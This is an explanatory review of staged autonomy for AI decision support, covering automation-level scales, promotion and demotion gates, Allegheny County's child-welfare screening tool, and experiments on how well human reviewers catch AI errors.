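# Staged autonomy for AI decision support: advice, human-approved proposals, delegated routing and the gates between them

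## The three stages and the decision to move between them

Staged autonomy means giving an AI system authority over decisions in steps, each taken only when people judge that the system's record justifies it. In the first stage, the system advises and a person decides. In the second, it prepares complete decisions that take effect once a person approves them. In the third, it decides some kinds of cases alone, within written limits, and passes the rest to people. Versions of this arrangement appear in child-welfare screening, insurance claims, breast screening and software development, under many names.

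Engineers have been defining levels of automation since the 1970s. AI agents have revived the subject. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions through other software, such as sending a payment, editing a file or renewing a prescription, as well as to produce text. An organization that installs one has to decide what the agent may do without human approval.

### A refund desk, stage by stage

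This section explains all its terms with an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods. The shop gets 1,000 refund requests a week. Its clerks pay about 900 and refuse about 100. One request, with a photo attached, comes from a customer whose $40 kettle arrived cracked.

The shop starts its new AI system in *shadow mode*: the system produces an output on every live request, and the shop records the output and compares it with the clerk's decision, but nobody uses it. The clerk who handles the kettle never sees it. She looks at the photo, decides to refund and makes the payment, and if she does nothing the customer gets no money, exactly as before. The comparison yields an *agreement rate*, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers judge the same way. That number needs care. A program that approved every single request would agree with this shop's clerks 90% of the time and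 would miss all 100 refusals, so the shop has to count the refusals separately. (Some disagreements will also turn out to be the clerk's mistake.)

In the *advisory stage*, the AI gives a score, a forecast or a recommendation, and a person makes and carries out the decision. The clerk opens the kettle request and sees "refund likely justified" next to the photo, but she still decides whether to refund the customer and enters the payment herself. If she goes home without acting, the recommendation has no effect and the customer waits.

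In *staging*, the AI prepares a complete decision or action, which takes effect only after a person approves it. For the kettle refund, the AI prepares a $40 payment to the original card and writes a reply to the customer. The clerk approves, changes or rejects the refund, and on approval the software makes the payment. If she does nothing, the refund stays in the queue. The share of outputs that she rejects or changes is the *override rate*.

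That last default makes it staging. Suppose the shop has a backlog and sets the software to pay any prepared refund that no clerk has rejected within 24 hours. The clerk sees the same screen and buttons, but the software now pays the refund if she does nothing. The shop has left staging, possibly without anyone noticing that it made a decision.

Staging also depends on the clerk reading what she approves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. At the refund desk, a clerk with this bias might approve forty prepared refunds in five minutes because the last four hundred were fine.

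In *delegated routing*, the AI sorts cases within set limits. It settles some, sends others down a lighter path, and passes the rest to people. On a lighter path, a $120 claim might need one signature instead of two. The shop writes down its *authority limits*, the bounds on what the AI may decide alone. The AI may pay damage claims of up to $50 that include a photo and come from customers with at most two refunds in the past year, but it may not refuse a claim. The kettle falls within these limits, so the software pays the customer within a minute. A $300 mixer falls outside them, so that claim goes to a clerk. Passing a case from the AI to a person is called *escalation*, and a low confidence score or a customer's request for a human can also trigger it.

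Under delegated routing, people check decisions only after they have taken effect, if at all. This is called *retrospective review*, and it can cover every decision or a sample. If nobody does it, wrong payments stand. Small samples catch fewer errors than one might expect. Suppose the AI pays 400 claims a week, 2% of them wrongly, and a clerk rechecks 20 at random. The chance that her sample contains none of the eight wrong payments is about 0.98²⁰, or two in three, so in most weeks she will find no errors.

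A *promotion gate* is the point at which named people decide, on stated evidence, whether the system may move to a stage with more authority. At the shop, the head of customer service and the finance manager make this decision. After three months of staging, they look at the override rate for small damage claims and have a second clerk redo 300 of the approved refunds without seeing what the AI proposed. They want the second check because a very low override rate could mean either that the proposals are good or that the first clerk has stopped reading them. *Demotion* moves the system back to a stage with less authority, either by human decision or by an automatic rule. The shop's rule returns small damage claims to staging as soon as a month's sample turns up more than three wrong payments.

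Each kind of case has its own gate, so one AI system can be at several stages at once. This one might refund cracked kettles on its own, prepare larger refunds for approval and only advise on suspected fraud. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, likewise treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

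### Where the levels come from

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work unaided, so the practical problem was how a person and a computer should share it. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale's ten levels were a reply to the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

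In the 2000 version of the scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. The refund shop's 24-hour timer is a step of only one level, from 5 to 6, but it means the computer carries out its suggestion, rather than holding it, when the person does nothing.

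*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) separates four functions (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it) and lets the level of automation differ between them, instead of using a single scale. At the refund desk in its advisory stage, the AI fetches the order history and inspects the photo with no human involvement, while the clerk decides and makes the payment. "Advice only" therefore covers quite different arrangements. A clerk who sees the whole file plus a score is in a stronger position than one who sees only three facts the software selected, although both formally make the decision.

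In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels, each named after the user's role. To illustrate them, they imagine giving the same request to an agent at every level, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

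- An *operator* plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
- A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- A *consultant* comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may have no way to take the work over.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants a sign-off, for example on a report format that it has already picked.
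- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The approver's role worries them most, for the same reason that staging worried the refund shop. They ask how designers can keep users engaged enough to avoid rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The shop can answer the second question with a dollar figure, but an agent with an open-ended research task has no such figure. Even so, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) already builds the five roles into a scoring tool for companies. An agent whose user is only an observer lands in the highest of the tool's three risk tiers, whatever its other scores.

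Newer scales come closer to the three stages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has separate levels for proposing an action, acting after human approval and acting alone within bounds. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for repairing faults in very large computer networks, with levels from "advisory" through "supervised" and "monitored" to "autonomous". The table gives a rough correspondence and also includes the scale of Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, whose levels of allowed autonomy run from A1 to A5.

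| Scale | Advisory stage | Staging | Delegated routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, in the 2000 wording | Levels 2 to 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 and above, inside the limits |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Approver, for consequential actions | Approver, for everything else |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3, where a person approves the action | A3, where the action is reversible; A4 |
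| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* | Level 0 | Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3 |

The match is only approximate in places. The ExxonMobil level A3 covers both actions that wait for approval and actions that go ahead because someone can undo them, although these give the person on duty different jobs.

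### A permission, not a measure of ability

An AI that pays refunds alone is not necessarily better than one that only advises. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each system separately for capability and allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with the levels nicknamed for the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result sets a ceiling on autonomy, so a C4 system can go no higher than A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering who answers for a failure and whether anyone can reverse it. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

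The main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from oil drilling. Given the request "find and fix data gaps", it detects the gap, reads the logs to diagnose the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Its capability is scored C4 because it plans across several steps. The company still keeps it at A3, where a human supervisor approves the consequential actions, because a badly run repair job can corrupt every system that draws on the same data. The company could also run it at A2, where people carry out the repairs it recommends, and could later move it up or down without scoring its capability again.

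A second system answers questions about oil and gas wells for engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability score of C3 would permit A3, but the company keeps it at A2, advice only. Here the reasons lie almost entirely outside the software. There is no independent record to check its answers against, and nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. The two cases show how one company decides how much autonomy to permit, but they do not test whether its reasoning prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the framework across more applications to future work.

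Feng and colleagues also say that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, but their proposed test for autonomy mixes the two. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and counts it as fully autonomous if it passes every task. Otherwise, the evaluator adds more human involvement each round until the agent succeeds. A weak agent designed to run alone would fail the first round, so the test would rate it below the level its designers chose.

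If the shop installs a new version of the refund desk's software that reads photos more accurately, the ceiling may rise, but the $50 limit stays until the two managers change it. Permission can also fall without any loss of accuracy. Over the holidays, when half the clerks are away and nobody has time for the weekly sample, the shop has good reason to go back to staging. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, makes a shortage of people to check the work grounds for immediate demotion.

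### What the scales leave out

A scale describes the levels of autonomy but not when to move between them. Critics complained early on that the ten levels gave designers no guidance, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the original report was not meant to give any. The more recent scales go only a little further. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which developers would have to renew whenever an agent's tools or surroundings change. A certificate would establish that an agent stays at or below a given level, but not whether that level is justified. Zheng and colleagues expect a system to advance as "operational confidence grows", without saying how much confidence is enough.

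Several 2026 frameworks agree that progression between stages should depend on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) takes this position, and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) takes a similar one for medicine. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists the evidence to collect, including agreement, override and incident rates, and leaves the thresholds to each field. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) focuses on the conditions for promotion, and requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization each time.

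The principle is harder to apply than to state. Suppose the refund shop's second clerk redoes her 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors. The managers can then be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 cases only about one time in twenty. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs. The managers also learn almost nothing from 300 cases about a type of fraud that turns up once in 5,000 requests.

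## Advice only: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records to score the risk to the children in each report. Officially the tool only advises, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as supporting professional judgment rather than replacing it. The county's website still presented the tool as in use in October 2026. The county has changed both the model and the rules around it several times. The best-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, describe the first version, which the county retired in 2018.

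### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, and the tool plays no part in those cases. The county may choose whether to investigate the remaining reports, about 85% of the total, most of which allege neglect. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's data warehouse and recommends whether to investigate. The screener also runs the tool. A supervisor then reviews the file and makes the final decision.

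The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the estimated chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. The model draws on earlier reports, court and jail records, birth records and contact with other county services, but not on race. It scores every child in the household, and the screener sees only the highest score.

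The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and screeners could not read everything in the data warehouse. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Mistakes in either direction are serious. An investigator, who never sees the tool's score, visits the home, may question teachers and relatives, and can start the process of removing a child.

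### A default is more than advice

From the start, if any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the county would investigate unless a supervisor overrode the label. Today the county calls this rule the high-risk protocol. It applies to scores of 18 to 20 when at least one child in the household is under 16, and staff see a notice instead of the score.

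In November 2018 the county added a low-risk protocol, under which the default is not to investigate. At first it required a top score below 10 and no child under 12, and it covered only about 4% of reports. In October 2019 the county widened it to families with a top score of up to 12 and no child under 7. Staff can still choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval.

These defaults go beyond advice because the software fills in a decision. In the refund desk's advisory stage, nothing happened until the clerk made her own decision. Here, a high-risk notice stands unless a supervisor overrides it. This is close to staging, except that rejecting the proposal takes more work than accepting it. European law has its own test for when advice effectively settles an outcome.

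Widening the low-risk rule also gave the software more autonomy, since it could then propose the outcome for more families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its leadership makes such changes, with input from frontline staff and the department's own data analysis. It does not give a standard that the tool had to meet first.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault corrupted some of the scores. Database queries returned zeros where a family did have a record, so the model worked from an incomplete history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether workers follow wrong scores, since nobody could ethically show them false ones on purpose. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one shown. They excluded reports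 where staff had no choice, leaving 11,802 from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool was introduced.

The tool changed which reports workers investigated, but not the overall share, which stayed at about 45%. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

Workers did not follow the tool blindly, however. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Later findings also supported their choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

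The 57% figure is hard to interpret. Workers still investigated most of the wrongly labeled families, but the errors were usually small, so many of these families probably belonged just below the cutoff. The study also does not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Workers who read the files carefully and largely ignored the scores would produce much the same pattern. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

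De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They had heard the caller's account, and they could still open the original records, which were correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. That last advantage fades as people leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less-experienced workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. A county that relied on the 2016–17 result today would be relying partly on people who may have left. (Laboratory and clinical experiments have tested reviewers under more controlled conditions.)

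In more recent research, workers also relied on their own judgment. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context.

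### The tool alone, and workers using it

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions workers made with the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that investigated every discretionary report scoring 15 or more. The tool alone would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the workers.

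The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all their analyses with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, original data | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
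| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In the corrected data, the tool alone would still have produced a gap more than twice as large as the workers did, so the main finding held. But the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool was introduced, compared with 2.3 in the original data. The tool alone had also been more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%), but was slightly less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

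The tool-only rule is hypothetical, and the county says it never lets the tool decide alone. The size of the tool's gap also depends on the cutoff. Among cutoffs from 10 to 20, a cutoff of 15 gives the second-largest gap, although the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff in that range. A gap does not by itself prove unfairness, because the need for help may differ between groups.

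Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out what information the workers had that the tool lacked. The workers' most basic complaint was that the score did not properly reflect what the caller had just reported. One caseworker wanted to dismiss a report about a family with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a home investigation could do no good. Another planned to override a low-risk notice because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and someone had made a similar report before. Workers also discounted old records. GroupLens' account of the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes one who considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant to the present.

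Nine of the thirteen workers thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they did not. Black families tend to have more such history, so correcting the scores for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it to. Workers also asked whether there was food in the house or whether a child was in danger now, while the model predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years.

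Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers before the tool, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to September 2019. They found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points from a starting level of 10.9. The two results are compatible, since workers and tool together can do better than either alone. Among reports scoring 18 to 20 the gap fell by 6 points, about 65%, and the researchers think that the default accounts for much of the improvement. *Across all scores the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly recovered, while in the top group the drop lasted.*

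If they are right, the part of the system that goes beyond advice has produced much of the effect. It may also have led to more needless intrusion. In the top group, the share of reports that led to an investigation but no foster placement within six months went up, though this could instead mean that families got help early enough to stay together. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a risk score in child protection elsewhere, found that access to the score narrowed racial disparities among low-risk children.

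### Objections and the county's replies

Critics' most common objection is that the records are biased. The county has far more data on people who use public services than on those who pay for private therapy, and about half of its reports involve a Black child, although 13.5% of its population is Black. The model predicts removal from home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that the tool resulted in higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

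The county replies that racial gaps have narrowed since it introduced the tool, but some of its figures deserve less weight. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found an 83% reduction in the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports, but the published version puts the reduction at 65%. The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford researchers, covering October 2019 to March 2021. The department's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that the gap in investigations fell by 32%, but that result was not statistically significant. The study period also included the pandemic and other policy changes.

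Another objection is that staff feel pressure to match the score. The county's own review acknowledges interviews in which some screeners described such pressure or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. The county answers that supervisors regularly override the defaults, and figures from two studies support this. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors dismissed reports for 21% of the children whose recalculated scores carried a mandatory label, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that supervisors dismissed 34% of the reports that showed the label on screen. The county also plans better training, and feedback to screeners on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. Such feedback could improve their judgment, but it could also add to the pressure if the county judges overrides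 against the model's own predictions.

Families have less recourse than staff. Only the screening office sees the score, so investigators cannot explain it to parents. This keeps the score from influencing the investigation, but it also makes errors in the records hard for families to discover or dispute. In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services considers many of the groups' concerns unjustified and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. It promises to keep the public informed about its algorithms, but its planned improvements do not include a way for families to see or challenge their own scores.

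## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues could see which reports workers investigated, but not whether anyone had noticed a wrong score. Experimenters can come closer to measuring this by planting the errors themselves. They then know which AI outputs are wrong, and can count how many of these a reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

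Most experiments on people and AI measure whether people do better with AI than without it. That is the right comparison for the advisory stage, where a person decides in any case. When the AI proposes a complete decision and the organization pays a reviewer to improve on it, the organization also needs to know whether the reviewed decisions are better than the AI's own.

### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

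In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results). The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

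The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Distrust does not explain this, since only 16% said in a survey afterward that the AI was inaccurate, and seeing its predictions moved their own estimates about 18% closer to them. The average combines two opposite effects: the radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but did worse than they would have without it when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

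Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without the AI)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present. The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. An ideal reader would give the AI's evidence and her own a weight of 1 each, counting only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, so they underweighted the AI's evidence. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

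Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI, relying only on the same shadow, makes a prediction that is four times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she goes to about 30% because she counts the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to calculate who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, one of the conditions studied, radiologists would take part in about 51% of cases even if a missed diagnosis were treated as extremely harmful, and in most of those they would do better without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers did not try this rule in a clinic. Still, by their calculation, splitting cases between the AI and unaided radiologists would work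 better than showing radiologists the AI's predictions, which undermines the idea that staging is always a safe halfway point between advice and delegated routing.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Results from one experiment with one image classifier may not generalize. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the pooled results as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance in standard deviations. A negative number means that the combination did worse.

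| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

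Two tasks from one research group illustrate the last two rows. The AI alone was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying bird photos, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

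If so, an approval step that improved on a weak system's results may worsen those of its successor, even if nobody changes the step. But these findings are averages over all cases, and many organizations employ reviewers mainly to stop rare, very damaging mistakes. A reviewer who reliably stopped those could be worth having even if she slightly lowered average accuracy, and the meta-analysis does not measure whether reviewers stop them.

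Language models have produced the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model plus their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

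### What happens when the advice is wrong on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test, a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

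Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That figure is an average over six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

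These results suggest that training may not solve the problem. The physicians had recently learned to look for such errors, were free not to use the AI, and had more than 12 minutes per case. However, the trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is much worse than sound advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

Shaw and Nave did include such a group in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. (In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Two-thirds of the participants could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random and with equal confidence.

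People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When participants consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. People with the assistant were also almost 12 points more confident than people working alone, although about half its answers were false.

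Even so, access to this assistant slightly improved people's overall results, which averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%). An AI can therefore raise a team's results even when its users catch few of its mistakes. A manager who sees only the overall improvement might credit the human check for it.

Both experiments concern advice. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to staging, in which an AI drafts a reply to a patient's message and the doctor edits it or sends it unchanged. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the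 drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* notes that all but one sent at least one faulty reply. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because the exercise was a simulation and no patient received the messages.

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look, next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly,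 moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Reviewers need to catch errors without rejecting good output. *EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts did both when checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

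The balance between catches and false alarms depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who performs like these experts catches 22 errors, misses 28 and disputes 95 correct outputs. If only ten are wrong, she catches four or five and disputes 99 correct ones. More than nine in ten of her objections are then mistaken, and colleagues who check them will learn to take them less seriously. She may well lose confidence in them too and stop objecting.

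The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer, but someone who has found nothing wrong in the last 300 cases has less reason to look hard at the next one. None of the planted-error experiments tests this assumption, because they all use far more errors than a working system should produce: three in six for the Pakistani physicians, four in 18 for the patient messages, and 12 in 40 for the mammograms.

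*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses field data on nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, though deaths are a crude measure of missed clots and false alarms. Managers who saw only the override rate could easily take the drop as a reason to give the AI more autonomy.

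The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period. Heavy workloads are a plausible reason for review to fail, but in a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers. Some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and their accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. But participants who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer adopted it about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

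### What the reviewer knows that the AI does not

Reviewers add most when they have information of their own, as the Allegheny screeners did when they had spoken to the caller. But seeing an AI's answer can lead them to use that information less. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on chest X-rays, radiologists working without AI predictions benefited most from clinical history in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed, and they did worst in those cases.

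Some of that change is sensible, since a reader with a more precise picture of the image needs the history less. But the radiologists discounted the history about 2.6 times as much as a rational reader would have. Their activity on the screen suggested they were still working hard, but they spent less of it on the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found no such interference on average, so the loss may matter mainly in the minority of cases where the history is decisive, which are also the cases where a hospital most needs a human reviewer.

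Another obstacle is the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A reviewer can look up a drug dose in a moment but may have to redo the whole case to check a diagnosis.

Human review can work well when checking is easy. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who reads such a note remembers what she said, so she can quickly spot a wrong word. Reviewers still have trouble noticing omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. This difficulty may also explain why the experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives.

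### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the underlying task if an AI does most of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at clinics in Poland and report that doctors found such growths in a smaller share of patients after the clinics had introduced AI than before.

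This observational study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or avoid it. The later patients may have been different, the doctors may have been busier, or the doctors may have used AI for the examinations where they expected to find something. A firmer test would randomly assign doctors to months of work with or without AI and then have all of them examine comparable patients unaided.

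If the effect is real, it weakens demotion as a safeguard. A company that returns an AI system to the advisory stage after a run of errors assumes that its staff can still do the work. After two years of approving the system's proposals, some staff may be out of practice, and those hired in the meantime may never have learned to do the work themselves.

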